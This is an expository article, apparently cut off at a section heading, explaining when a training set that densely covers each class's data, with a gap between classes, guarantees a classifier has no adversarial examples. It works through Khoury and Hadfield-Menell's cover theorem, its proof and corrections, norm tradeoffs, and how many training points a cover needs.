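# When a training set that covers the data guarantees the absence of adversarial examples

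## What do a cover, a class gap and an adversarial example mean here?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "7" to a scanned digit. Most classifiers today learn from a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels. An adversarial example is, loosely, an input that a classifier gets wrong after somebody has altered it very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Neural networks that label ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail badly on such inputs, and researchers have spent more than a decade proposing defences and breaking them.

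Suppose the training examples lie densely enough that every possible input has one of its own class nearby, and that the classes keep some minimum distance from each other. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves that, for certain classifiers, a small change to an input then cannot fool the classifier. How useful this result is depends on what "nearby", "distance" and "fool" mean, so the definitions come first.

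### Distances and the perturbation budget

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three per pixel in colour). A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so the distance between two images can be measured, and there is more than one way to do it. If an image with only two pixels changes from (0.2, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.3), the first pixel moves by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.4.

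The ball of radius r around a point contains everything within distance r of it. With two pixels, an ℓ2 ball is a disc and an ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2r. The two norms can differ more as the number of pixels grows. For example, adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image changes it by 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2. A claim of robustness must therefore specify the norm. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change, in that norm, that the adversary may make to an input.

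### Class supports, the gap between them, and covers

The support of a class is the set of all inputs that can occur with its label, including those that nobody has collected. For the class "car", it is every possible photograph of a car. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used a simpler example in their experiments, where the supports of the two classes are circles with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 3.

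The class gap, D, is the smallest distance between two points in the supports of different classes. For the circles, D is 2 in the ℓ2 norm but only about 1.41 in ℓ∞, because a diagonal step is shorter in that norm. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data "r-separated" when D is at least 2r, so the circles are 1-separated in ℓ2. The decision axis is the set of points equally near to two class supports and no nearer to any other. Here it is the circle of radius 2. Its distance from the data, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the reach, is always half the class gap, in this case 1.

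A training set is a δ-cover if every point of every class support lies within δ of a training point of the same class, and δ is then the cover radius. Eight evenly spaced points on the inner circle and 24 on the outer one make a 0.4-cover, because the points farthest from the training set, midway between two neighbours, are about 0.39 from the nearest training point on either circle. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell leave "of the same class" out of their definition, which makes no difference as long as δ is smaller than D, since any training point of another class is at least D away. *A quantum active learning algorithm for sampling against adversarial attacks* (Casares and Martin-Delgado, 2020) gives a more realistic example, a set of car images such that any possible image of a car is within δ of one of them.

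This is a cover of the class supports, not of the whole input space, which would take far more balls. For example, the two circles fit with a little room to spare inside the square that runs from −3.5 to 3.5 in both directions. The square has an area of 49 and a disc of radius 0.4 has an area of about 0.5, so covering the square takes at least 98 discs, compared with 32 for the circles. With thousands of dimensions, covering the whole space is infeasible. The covering number of a set is the least number of balls of a given radius that cover it, and the one that matters here is the covering number of the supports.

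### An adversarial example as an error in the tube

The ε-tube of a class is the set of all points within ε of its support. With ε = 0.5, the inner circle's tube is the ring between radii 0.5 and 1.5, and the outer circle's tube is the ring between radii 2.5 and 3.5. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define an ε-adversarial example as any point in a class's ε-tube that the classifier assigns a different label.

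A classifier that labels everything up to radius 1.3 "inner" and everything beyond "outer" is right on every input that can occur. It still has adversarial examples at ε = 0.5, because it is wrong on the ring between radii 1.3 and 1.5, though it has none at ε = 0.3. Moving its boundary out to radius 2 removes them for every budget below 1. With a larger budget, such as ε = 1.2, the two tubes overlap, and no classifier can avoid adversarial examples because it can't give a point in the overlap two labels at once. The budget therefore has to stay below half the class gap.

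The tube corresponds to an adversary who may start from any input that can occur, however rare, and move it by up to ε. Experiments usually start from test points and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation of up to ε. Yang and colleagues call this astuteness and define it as a probability over randomly drawn inputs. A classifier can be right in the ball around each of 10,000 test images and wrong elsewhere in the tube. An error on an input that turns up once in a billion draws barely lowers robust accuracy, but it disproves the claim that the classifier is right on the whole tube. A classifier that is right on the whole tube has perfect robust accuracy on any test set from those supports, whatever the mix of common and rare cases.

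The tube definition also assumes that each possible input has one definite label and that the true label does not change within a distance of ε. It needs both assumptions because most points in the tube lie off the support, where by definition no real input occurs, so their correct label has to come from the support nearby. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the second assumption "truth proximity". They sort the definitions in the literature by what each one compares with the classifier's answer on the perturbed input: its answer on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the perturbed input. They favour the last because only that comparison guarantees a real mistake. The tube definition uses the true label of the original, which under truth proximity is the same as the true label of the perturbed input.

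Truth proximity can fail, as in the images reproduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), whose true label changes under a small perturbation. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes an unchanged label part of the definition. The usual practice, as *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) notes, is to limit the norm of the perturbation and assume that the label stays the same. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that this assumption can fail on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network trained for robustness still called one of their altered images a 0, with 91% confidence, although most people would read it as an 8, so keeping the original label is arguably a mistake at that size of perturbation.

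A guarantee about the tube gives no protection against attacks that use inputs outside it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, observes that the field has no standard definition of an adversarial example. He prefers to include any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to a natural image.

### Thin data in a large space

A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in 30,000 dimensions. Most points in that space look like static. An image has to satisfy many constraints to be a picture of a car, as Casares and Martin-Delgado put it, though they are hard to write down. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, like a curve or a curved sheet. Under the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. If the surrounding space has d dimensions and the manifold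 has k, then k is the intrinsic dimension of the data and d − k is the codimension.

This is an assumption about the world, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell start from it without deriving it. The definitions so far do not depend on it, because gaps, covers and tubes are defined using only distances. It affects how many training points a cover takes and where the adversarial examples are.

If the two circles lie in a space of 501 dimensions, they are still curves, with k = 1 and a class gap of 2, and the same 32 points still make a 0.4-cover. But the tube always has the full dimension of the space, and 500 independent directions now lead off the data from each point on a circle. Ordinary training offers no examples along these directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this is a main source of adversarial examples, because learning to classify points correctly on a thin surface is much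 easier than learning to do so all around it.

They tested where attacks point by training small networks on the circles and perturbing inputs with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in a direction that raises the network's error. With codimension 500, 93% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data, but in so many dimensions nearly every random direction is too. The two-dimensional case is better evidence, because 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, while only about 11% of random directions would be.

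### Classifiers and training methods

The nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest to reason about, gives an input the label of the closest training point. The Voronoi cell of a training point is the region of inputs closer to it than to any other training point, so the classifier's decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* that the cells fill the entire space, whereas balls around the training points can leave holes or overlap. With the 32 training points above (one of each class due east of the centre), the radius of the decision boundary varies between about 1.95 and 2.02, compared with the ideal radius of 2.

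Neural networks don't store such a map of cells. The best-known way to make them robust is adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches the ball around each training point for the perturbation that the network handles worst, then adjusts the network to get that one right. The aim is to give the network a safe radius, ρ, a distance around each training point within which it is guaranteed to give that point's label. Real adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, because the search can miss the worst perturbation. For their analysis, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume an ideal version that always succeeds, with a safe radius of half the class gap. Fitting every training point together with a ball around it is also called robust memorisation.

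Smoothness can also give a safe radius. Many classifiers compute a score f and use its sign as the label. The Lipschitz constant, L, bounds how much the score can change per unit of change in the input: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖. If the score at a training point is 1 and L is 2, the sign cannot flip within a distance of 0.5. For the circles, the score "2 minus the distance from the centre" is 1 on the inner circle and −1 on the outer one, with L = 1. Its sign is therefore correct at any distance less than 1 from the data, and no classifier could do better.

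### Where the idea came from

The idea that a dense enough sample determines the answer was used in surface reconstruction before it was applied to classifiers. *Basics* (Dey, 2006), the opening chapter of a textbook on surface reconstruction, describes the problem as approximating a shape from the coordinates of points on it, such as those a laser scanner collects from a machine part. With too few points, many different shapes fit equally well.

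Amenta and Bern (1999), in *Surface Reconstruction by Voronoi Filtering*, found a sampling density that suffices for smooth surfaces in three dimensions. The density depends on the distance to the medial axis, essentially the set of points that have more than one nearest point on the surface. The medial axis is close to the surface where the surface curves sharply or folds back near itself, so the sample has to be denser there. They proved that if the distance from each surface point to the nearest sample point is at most 0.1 times its distance to the medial axis, then certain triangles between the sample points form a polyhedron with the same topology as the surface, meaning the same pieces, holes and handles. Shewchuk (2026), in *Better Sampling Bounds for Restricted Delaunay Triangulations*, raises the constant from Dey's 0.18 to 0.3245 and cites Bjerkevik's result that it cannot reach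 0.72, because samples that sparse can fit topologically different shapes.

Amenta and Bern also found that the Voronoi cells of a dense sample are long, thin and nearly perpendicular to the surface. At the sampling density they used, a cell extends at least nine times as far off the surface, on each side, as it does along it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expected nearest-neighbour classifiers to do well because the cells are longest in the directions where an adversary has the most room to move.

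In 2018 Khoury, who had already worked on reconstruction with Shewchuk, and Hadfield-Menell applied these tools to classification. They replaced the medial axis with the decision axis, which leaves out any point whose nearest points all share a label. The medial axis of the two circles consists of the circle of radius 2 and the common centre, but the centre is equally near only to points with the same label, so the decision axis is just the circle of radius 2. They also replaced the adaptive density with a single δ for the whole dataset, which is simpler but requires sampling everywhere as densely as where two classes come closest. Because a classifier only has to get the labels right, not rebuild a shape, they didn't need the triangulations, whose size for n points in d dimensions can grow like n to the power d/2.

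## Why do a close enough cover and a class gap rule out adversarial examples?

An adversary who moves an input by at most ε changes its distance from any training point by at most ε. If the input started close to a training point of its own class and far from those of every other class, a small enough move cannot change which class is nearest. Theorem 3 of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell specifies how small the move and how close the training points must be for this to hold for every possible input.

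### Two limits on the cover radius

The theorem gives one limit for nearest-neighbour classifiers and a stricter one for an idealised form of adversarial training. Both assume that the budget ε is smaller than the reach, the distance between the data and the decision axis. A nearest-neighbour classifier is right on the whole ε-tube if

δ ≤ 2(reach − ε).

The ball-based classifier, meaning idealised adversarial training with a safe radius equal to the reach, is right on the whole ε-tube if

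δ ≤ reach − ε.

The reach is half the class gap D, so these limits are D − 2ε and D/2 − ε. For the circles of radius 1 and 3, D is 2, so a budget of ε = 0.5 gives limits of 1 and 0.5. The 32 evenly spaced training points described earlier form a 0.4-cover, which is within both limits.

It is often more useful to fix the training set and calculate what budget it can withstand. The nearest-neighbour classifier withstands any budget below (D − δ)/2, and the ball-based classifier any budget below D/2 − δ. For the 32 points, these limits are 0.8 and 0.6. As the cover gets finer, both limits approach D/2, the most that any classifier can withstand. According to the paper's appendix, the nearest-neighbour decision boundary also approaches the decision axis as the sample gets denser.

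The reach is exactly half the gap D between classes. If the classes have closed and bounded supports, there are two inputs a and b from different classes that are exactly D apart. Their midpoint is D/2 from each. No other input is closer to the midpoint, because it would differ in class from a or from b and would lie less than D/2 + D/2 = D away from it. The midpoint is therefore on the decision axis, at a distance of D/2 from the data. No point on the axis is closer to the data, since a point at distance s from two classes puts them within 2s of each other, and 2s must be at least D.

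### The proof

The proof rests on the triangle inequality: a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Take any point q in the tube of some class. Three other points matter:

- p, an input of that class within ε of q, which exists because q is in the tube
- x, a training point of that class within δ of p, which exists because the training set is a δ-cover
- y, any training point of another class, which must be at least D from p

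Going from q to x by way of p gives

‖q − x‖ ≤ ‖q − p‖ + ‖p − x‖ ≤ ε + δ.

Going from p to y by way of q gives

D ≤ ‖p − y‖ ≤ ‖p − q‖ + ‖q − y‖ ≤ ε + ‖q − y‖,

so y is at least D − ε from q. The nearest training point therefore has the right label if ε + δ < D − ε, which rearranges to δ < D − 2ε.

For the ball-based classifier, the bound on ‖q − x‖ is enough. If ε + δ is at most D/2, then q lies in the ball around x and gets x's label.

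The nearest-neighbour classifier works with a cover twice as coarse because it can also be correct outside the balls around the training points. If a point is more than D/2 from every training point, the ball-based classifier could give it any label. The nearest-neighbour classifier still labels it correctly as long as the closest training point of the correct class is nearer than every training point of another class. The argument does not rely on manifolds, smoothness or dimension, so it works for any class supports with a gap between them.

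Two details of the published statement need correcting. First, it allows δ to equal the limit, which can leave a tie. Suppose one class fills the segment from −1 to 0 on a line and the other is the single point 2. With ε = 0.5, the nearest-neighbour limit is 1, and training on −1 and 2 gives a cover radius of exactly 1. If an adversary moves the input 0 to 0.5, it is 1.5 from both training points, and the classifier could assign it to either class. If the segment starts at −1.1 instead, with the training point at that end, the classifier gets 0.5 wrong. So δ must be strictly less than the limit, and no looser limit can hold in general. Second, the ball-based classifier has a similar problem when the training set contains a closest pair, such as 0 and 2, because the balls of radius 1 around them share the point 1. Excluding the surface of each ball solves this, but it also requires a strict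 inequality.

The paper also states the theorem for the ℓp distance with any p above 0, but the theorem can fail when p is below 1. The ℓp distance raises each coordinate difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, and it obeys the triangle inequality only when p is at least 1. With p = 1/2, the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (1 + 1)² = 4, but the distances from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (1, 0) to (1, 1) add up to only 1 + 1 = 2. To see the theorem fail for this p, let one class consist of (0, 0) and (0, 0.9) and the other of (2, 0), and train on (0, 0.9) and (2, 0). The reach is 1 and δ is 0.9, which is below the limit of 1 for ε = 0.5. But perturbing (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) puts it about 2.74 from the training point of its own class and 1.5 from that of the other class. The theorem holds for the norms that researchers normally use, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

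### Other safe radii, and one input at a time

Nothing in the ball-based argument depends on the radius being D/2. Suppose that a classifier has a safe radius ρ around every training point, whether from adversarial training, a small Lipschitz constant or anything else. Every point in the tube is within δ + ε of a training point of the right class, so the classifier has no ε-adversarial examples if

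δ + ε ≤ ρ.

This is the most portable version of the result, though whether trained networks really have a safe radius is a separate question.

The nearest-neighbour argument also works for a single input. If the nearest training point of the input's own class is closer than D − 2ε, no perturbation of up to ε can make the classifier mislabel it, even if the training set leaves the rest of the support uncovered. For example, removing five neighbouring training points from the 24 on the outer circle leaves a quarter of that circle empty. With ε = 0.5, the guarantee is lost only in the middle of the empty stretch, about 14% of the outer circle. If an adversary moves the input at the centre of the stretch inwards by 0.5, the input ends up about 2.2 from the nearest outer training point and at most about 1.6 from an inner one, so the classifier mislabels it.

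If a training set covers 99% of inputs closely enough, robust accuracy is therefore at least 99%. The full theorem is the special case where the training set covers 100%.

It is even possible to do without D. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, study nearest-neighbour classifiers whose stored points can be learned instead of copied from the training set. Let a be the distance from an input to the nearest stored point of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest one of any other class. A perturbation of size r can raise a by at most r and lower b by at most r, so the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is at least

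(b − a)/2.

Anyone with the input, its true label and the stored points can calculate this number. If the stored points are real inputs, b is at least D, so the number exceeds ε whenever a is below D − 2ε. This is the single-input guarantee again. An earlier proof of the same bound used other properties of norms. Voráček and Hein showed that the triangle inequality is enough, so the bound also applies to distances that don't come from a norm.

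The bound (b − a)/2 is often too cautious. In ℓ2, the boundary between two stored points is flat and lies halfway between them, and an input's distance from it is (b² − a²)/(2c), where c is the distance between the stored points. Since c can't exceed a + b, this distance is at least (b − a)/2, with equality only if the input lies on the straight line between the stored points. With many stored points, finding the exact smallest perturbation is harder, but Voráček and Hein show that it takes polynomial time for classifiers that use ℓ2 distances. For those that use ℓ∞ distances, it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so bounds that are quick to compute matter more.

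### Parallel planes

The general limits are conservative in the same way, as one of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's examples shows. Each class fills a bounded, flat, k-dimensional plane, and the two planes are parallel and 2 apart, so D is 2 and the reach is 1. With ε = 0.5, the largest cover radii allowed are as follows.

| Classifier | General limit | Limit for flat planes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | D − 2ε = 1 | 2√(1 − ε) = 1.41 |
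| Constant on balls of radius D/2 | D/2 − ε = 0.5 | √(1 − ε²) = 0.87 |

Flatness helps because the adversary's step off the plane is perpendicular to the direction of the nearest training point. The general proof adds the two distances, ε + δ, as if they lay along one line. On a plane, the combined distance is √(ε² + δ²), by Pythagoras. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs this distance to be at most 2 − ε, and the ball-based classifier needs at most 1. Solving each condition for δ gives the last column.

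The flat limits are tight. If δ is 1.5, a perturbed input halfway to the decision axis can be 1.58 from its nearest correct training point, while a training point directly opposite on the other plane is 1.5 away. If δ is 0.9, the perturbed input can be at least 1.03 from every training point of its class. It is then outside all the balls, where the ball-based classifier may give any label, so the guarantee fails even though the label may still be correct.

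The relaxed limits, however, rely on the Pythagorean step, which assumes that the plane continues directly beneath the perturbed input and has a training point within δ of that spot. This can fail at the edge of a bounded plane. Suppose that an input sits on the edge, its nearest training point is 1.41 further in, and a training point of the other class is directly above the edge. Moving the input 0.25 outwards and 0.43 upwards, which a budget of 0.5 allows, puts it 1.72 from the nearest training point of its own class but only 1.59 from the other class. A grid with training points along the edges and at the corners avoids the problem, and the general limits hold even without such a grid.

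The 1.41 figure does not apply to individual inputs in a badly covered plane, because an adversary can move along the plane as well as away from it. If an input's only nearby training point is 1.41 away and a training point of the other class is directly opposite the input, a perturbation of just over 0.41 is enough to cause a misclassification.

Curvature can raise or lower the exact limit. On the inner circle, which bulges towards the other class, the nearest-neighbour classifier tolerates a cover radius of about 1.15 at ε = 0.5. On the outer circle, which curves around the other class, it tolerates about 1.55. The general limit of 1 is stricter than necessary for both circles. It becomes exact when the training point, the input, the perturbed input and a training point of another class lie on one line in that order, as they do when a support ends pointing straight at another class. Khoury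 and Hadfield-Menell reprinted the theorem in 2019 and repeated that its limits are sufficient but not always necessary.

### A restatement that doubles the distance

Casares and Martin-Delgado built a quantum algorithm to look for the class gap, because the theorem requires it. They make an easy mistake in restating the theorem. They define r as the class gap, the smallest distance between two classes, but then use r where the original has the reach. They assume that the classifier gives each training point's label to the whole ball of radius r around it, and their limit is δ < r − ε.

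If the two classes are {0} and {1} on a line, then r is 1. The ball of radius 1 around 0 runs from −1 to 1 and the ball of radius 1 around 1 runs from 0 to 2, so a classifier would have to give both labels to every point strictly between 0 and 1, which is impossible. The restated theorem is still logically valid, but in a case like this it applies to no classifier.

Using the restated limit without its premise can make an unsafe training set look safe. Suppose that one class is the segment from −0.5 to 0, the other is the point 1, and ε is 0.4. The restated limit on the cover radius is 0.6, so training on −0.5 and 1, with a cover radius of 0.5, appears to be enough. But perturbing the point 0 by ε gives 0.4, which is 0.9 from the training point of its own class and 0.6 from the other, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gets it wrong. The correct limits are 0.2 for nearest neighbour and 0.1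 for the ball-based classifier.

Their condition on the budget has the same flaw. They require ε < r so that no point is within ε of two classes, but with classes {0} and {1}, where r = 1, and ε = 0.6, the point 0.5 is within ε of both. The budget must be below r/2.

The paper is inconsistent about this quantity. In its diagram of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest data is r. The text says that a perfect machine would have a margin of r/2, which is correct if r is the class gap. Replacing r with r/2 throughout the theorem fixes the error. The search algorithm still works after this correction because it only estimates the gap, but anyone who put its estimate into the printed formula would collect too few training points.

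### What the proof takes for granted

**Disjoint supports.** The proof requires a positive gap between the classes. If one sloppy digit is legitimately both a 4 and a 9, then D is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing at any budget. If the gap is positive but the budget exceeds half of it, some errors are unavoidable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated that the best possible accuracy on points drawn evenly from the tubes of two classes is 1 minus half the share of the volume the tubes cover that lies in both. For the circles at ε = 1.2, the ring between radii 1.8 and 2.2 is in both tubes and makes up about 9% of the area they cover, so no classifier can exceed 95.5% accuracy.

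The guarantee requires correct labels, and a single wrong one breaks it. Suppose one of the eight training points on the inner circle is labelled "outer". Its Voronoi cell contains an eighth of the inner circle, and the nearest-neighbour classifier gets all those inputs wrong even without an adversary. At ε = 0.5, an adversary can also push inputs into the cell from either side, which raises the share of inner inputs at risk to about 29%. The ball-based classifier can't exist in this case, because the mislabelled point is only 0.77 from its neighbours on the circle, so the balls of radius 1 around them overlap and the overlap would need two labels.

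Fitting mislabelled training points also makes classifiers other than nearest neighbours vulnerable to adversarial examples. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved this for any data distribution in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. Ordinary test accuracy can still be high. They also found that labels flipped uniformly at random do more harm than the label errors typical of real datasets, so calculations based on random flips may overstate the damage.

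Errors in the inputs are less serious than errors in the labels. In their Appendix B, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell allow each training point to lie up to τ away from its class support, as long as τ is smaller than the reach. The nearest-neighbour limit then becomes

δ ≤ 2(reach − ε) − τ = D − 2ε − τ.

Only one step of the proof changes. A training point of another class may have moved up to τ closer, so its distance from a perturbed input is at least D − ε − τ instead of D − ε. With D = 2, ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the limit on δ falls from 1 to 0.8. Here δ is measured from the supports to the noisy training points. If δ describes the sample before the noise, each correct training point may also have moved up to τ farther away, so the limit falls by 2τ in total.

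D, δ and ε must refer to the same norm in the same space. Many classifiers compare inputs only after a neural network has turned them into another list of numbers, called an embedding. A cover and a gap in the embedding space guarantee robustness to changes in the embedding, but the adversary changes the input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that if the network has Lipschitz constant L around an input and the classifier withstands changes of size ε in the embedding, then the whole system withstands changes of size ε/L in the input. Without a bound on L, a tiny change in the input could produce an arbitrarily large change in the embedding, so robustness in the embedding would not guarantee robustness in the input. Khan and colleagues train their networks to respect such a bound but enforce it only at randomly sampled points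 near the training data, so they describe their models' robustness as empirical, not certified.

The training set must cover the true supports, which contain every possible input, not just the collected ones. A training set always covers itself perfectly, but this doesn't show that it covers the supports. Measuring how far test inputs are from the training set gives only a lower bound on δ, because an input missing from both sets could be farther away.

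The limits depend on D, the true gap between the classes, which can't be determined exactly from a finite sample. The smallest distance between training points of different classes, S, is at least D and usually larger, because the two closest possible inputs from different classes are unlikely to be in the training set. Lemma 18 of *Bracketing Uncertainty in Clustering Under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows that S exceeds D by at most the sum of the two classes' cover radii, so D lies between S − 2δ and S. The proof again uses the triangle inequality, applied to a path between two training points that passes through the two closest possible inputs.

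An estimate of the gap therefore requires an estimate of the cover radius. Once δ is known, however, the nearest-neighbour classifier can be shown to be robust without knowing D. Its safe radius is at least S/2, since a point less than S/2 from a training point is nearer to it than to any training point of another class. The safe-radius form then guarantees robustness if δ + ε < S/2. This condition can hold even when δ exceeds the theorem's own limit. Suppose the classes are the segments from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2, and the training points are −1 and 2. With ε = 0.4, the theorem requires δ to be below 0.2, but δ is 1. Since S is 3, δ + ε = 1.4 is still below S/2 = 1.5, so the classifier is robust.

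### What robustness in one norm costs in another

The theorem holds for each norm separately, and the best decision boundary can differ between norms. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this with two spheres that share a centre, one for each class. In ℓ2, the decision axis is the sphere halfway between them. In ℓ∞, a ball is a cube. If a cube rests on the north pole of the inner sphere and grows until its top corners touch the outer sphere, its centre is equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞ and so lies on the ℓ∞ decision axis.

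Let h be half the side length of the cube, let the radii be 1 and 3, and let the space have d dimensions. A top corner has d − 1 coordinates of size h and one of size 1 + 2h, so it touches the outer sphere when

(d − 1)h² + (1 + 2h)² = 9.

As the dimension d grows, h shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. It is 0.93 in two dimensions, 0.26 in 100 and 0.10 in 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. Since the centre of the cube is directly above the pole, h is also its ℓ2 distance from the inner sphere. A classifier whose boundary is the ℓ∞ decision axis therefore has ℓ2 adversarial examples at a distance of about h. If the boundary were the halfway sphere, that distance would be 1, which is larger by a factor of order √d.

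Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to dispute how Schott and colleagues (2018) interpreted their experiments. Schott and colleagues attacked a well-known MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and its accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks and to 0% under attacks that limit the number of altered pixels. They attributed this to overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that this is the result to expect from ℓ∞ training, since the most robust boundary in one norm should be weak in another. The alternative models that Schott and colleagues proposed show a similar pattern. One kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks.

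The spheres don't prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable, though. The theorem is about a single budget for all inputs, and by that measure the halfway sphere is optimal in ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2. Along a diagonal, the two spheres are only 2/√d apart in ℓ∞, so no classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ budget above 1/√d on every input. The halfway sphere withstands every budget below that, because an ℓ∞ change smaller than 1/√d is an ℓ2 change smaller than 1. The ℓ∞ decision axis does better only on particular inputs, such as those near the poles, where it leaves more room than the worst case requires.

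In other datasets the two norms do conflict, and two inputs in a plane are enough to show it. Let one class be (0, 0) and the other (1, 0.4). Half the class gap is 0.5 in ℓ∞ and about 0.54 in ℓ2, so one classifier can meet a budget of 0.49 in ℓ∞ and another can meet a budget of 0.53 in ℓ2. No classifier can meet both, because the point (0.48, 0.4) is 0.48 from the first class in ℓ∞ and 0.52 from the second in ℓ2, so it would need both labels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell are therefore right that, in general, no single boundary is always the most robust in every norm.

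*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes a more extreme conflict, between ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all coordinates. In its example, one feature is informative and hard to change under a small ℓ∞ budget, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget on it. Many weak features together are robust to the ℓ1 attacker, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all of them slightly at once. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer. The cover theorem does not apply to this task, because even the informative feature matches the label only with some probability, so there is no gap between the classes.

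How much protection carries over from one norm to another depends on how much their balls overlap. An ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ cube of the same radius, so a guarantee for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 also covers an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. But on a 28-by-28 image, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2.8 can make changes far outside that cube. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares the volumes of the two balls and their overlap, and concludes that defences designed for ℓ∞ attacks are not suitable against ℓ2 attacks.

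A classifier that measures distance in one norm can still have a guarantee in another, if the calculation accounts for the difference. For classifiers that use ℓ2 distances, Voráček and Hein certify robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by keeping b² − a² in the formula for the distance to the wall and measuring c, the distance between the two stored points, in ℓ1. The ℓ1 distance can be up to √d times the ℓ2 distance, so the certified budget can shrink by the same factor.

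## How many training points does a close enough cover take?

The number of training points needed depends mainly on the intrinsic dimension k of the data, and it grows exponentially with k. The dimension d of the surrounding space matters much less, although two of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorems seem to imply the opposite.

### Covering a cube

Suppose that a class support is a k-dimensional cube with sides of length s. Divide it into small cubes with sides of length Δ and put a training point at the centre of each. The inputs farthest from the training set are the corners of the small cubes, at a distance of √k · Δ/2, so the training set is a δ-cover if Δ = 2δ/√k. Each side of the large cube has room for s/Δ small ones, so the cover has about

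(√k · s / 2δ)^k

points, which has to be rounded up to a whole number per side. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell get the same formula from a grid with training points at the vertices.

Comparing volumes gives a lower limit. Each training point covers at most a k-dimensional ball of radius δ. If V_k is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius 1 (for k = 2 this is an area, π), then the ball has volume V_k · δ^k, and it takes at least

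s^k / (V_k · δ^k)

of them to cover the cube.

With s = 1 and δ = 0.25, the grid formula gives 8 points for k = 2, or 9 after rounding up to a 3-by-3 grid, and the lower limit is 6. For k = 20, the grid takes about 10¹⁹ points, while any cover needs at least about 4 × 10¹³. These two numbers are so far apart because a grid is an inefficient way to cover a high-dimensional cube with balls. But both formulas are proportional to (1/δ)^k, so halving the cover radius multiplies the number of points by 2^k, which is 4 for k = 2 and about a million for k = 20.

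Curved supports behave similarly. On a smooth k-dimensional manifold, the covering number for small δ is roughly proportional to the manifold's k-dimensional volume divided by δ^k. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, use the doubling dimension, which doesn't require a manifold. It is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest λ such that any ball can be covered by λ balls of half the radius. Each halving of δ then multiplies the covering number by at most λ. The doubling dimension is at most 3d for all of d-dimensional space, but only of order k at small scales on a k-dimensional manifold that does not curve too sharply or pass too many times through the same small ball.

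Covering the whole input space of MNIST would take far more training points. A digit has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25 is a cube with sides of 0.5. Two such cubes fit along each axis, so covering the space takes 2⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10²³⁶. No arrangement uses fewer, because these cubes fill the space without overlapping. If only 20 of the pixels varied, 2²⁰ cubes would be enough, or about a million.

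### What the ball-based method pays

On the parallel planes described earlier, the largest cover radius allowed is 2√(1 − ε) for the nearest-neighbour classifier and √(1 − ε²) for the ball-based one. Since the number of points is proportional to (1/δ)^k, the ball-based classifier needs

(2√(1 − ε) / √(1 − ε²))^k = (4 / (1 + ε))^(k/2)

times as many. For k = 20 and ε = 0.5, this is about 18,000 times. Theorem 4 of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell states the simpler bound 2^(k/2), which is 1,024 for k = 20 and holds for every budget below 1.

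The proof assumes that the covering number is a fixed multiple of volume divided by δ^k. This is accurate only if the planes are much larger than δ. If each plane is so small that a single ball covers it, both classifiers need one training point per class and the ratio is 1.

The number of training points the nearest-neighbour classifier needs also grows exponentially. For planes with k = 20 and sides of length 10, it needs at least 4 × 10¹⁸ points per plane at ε = 0.5. Its advantage over the ball-based classifier is a worst-case figure, since that classifier may happen to be right outside its balls too.

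### Why codimension seems to matter

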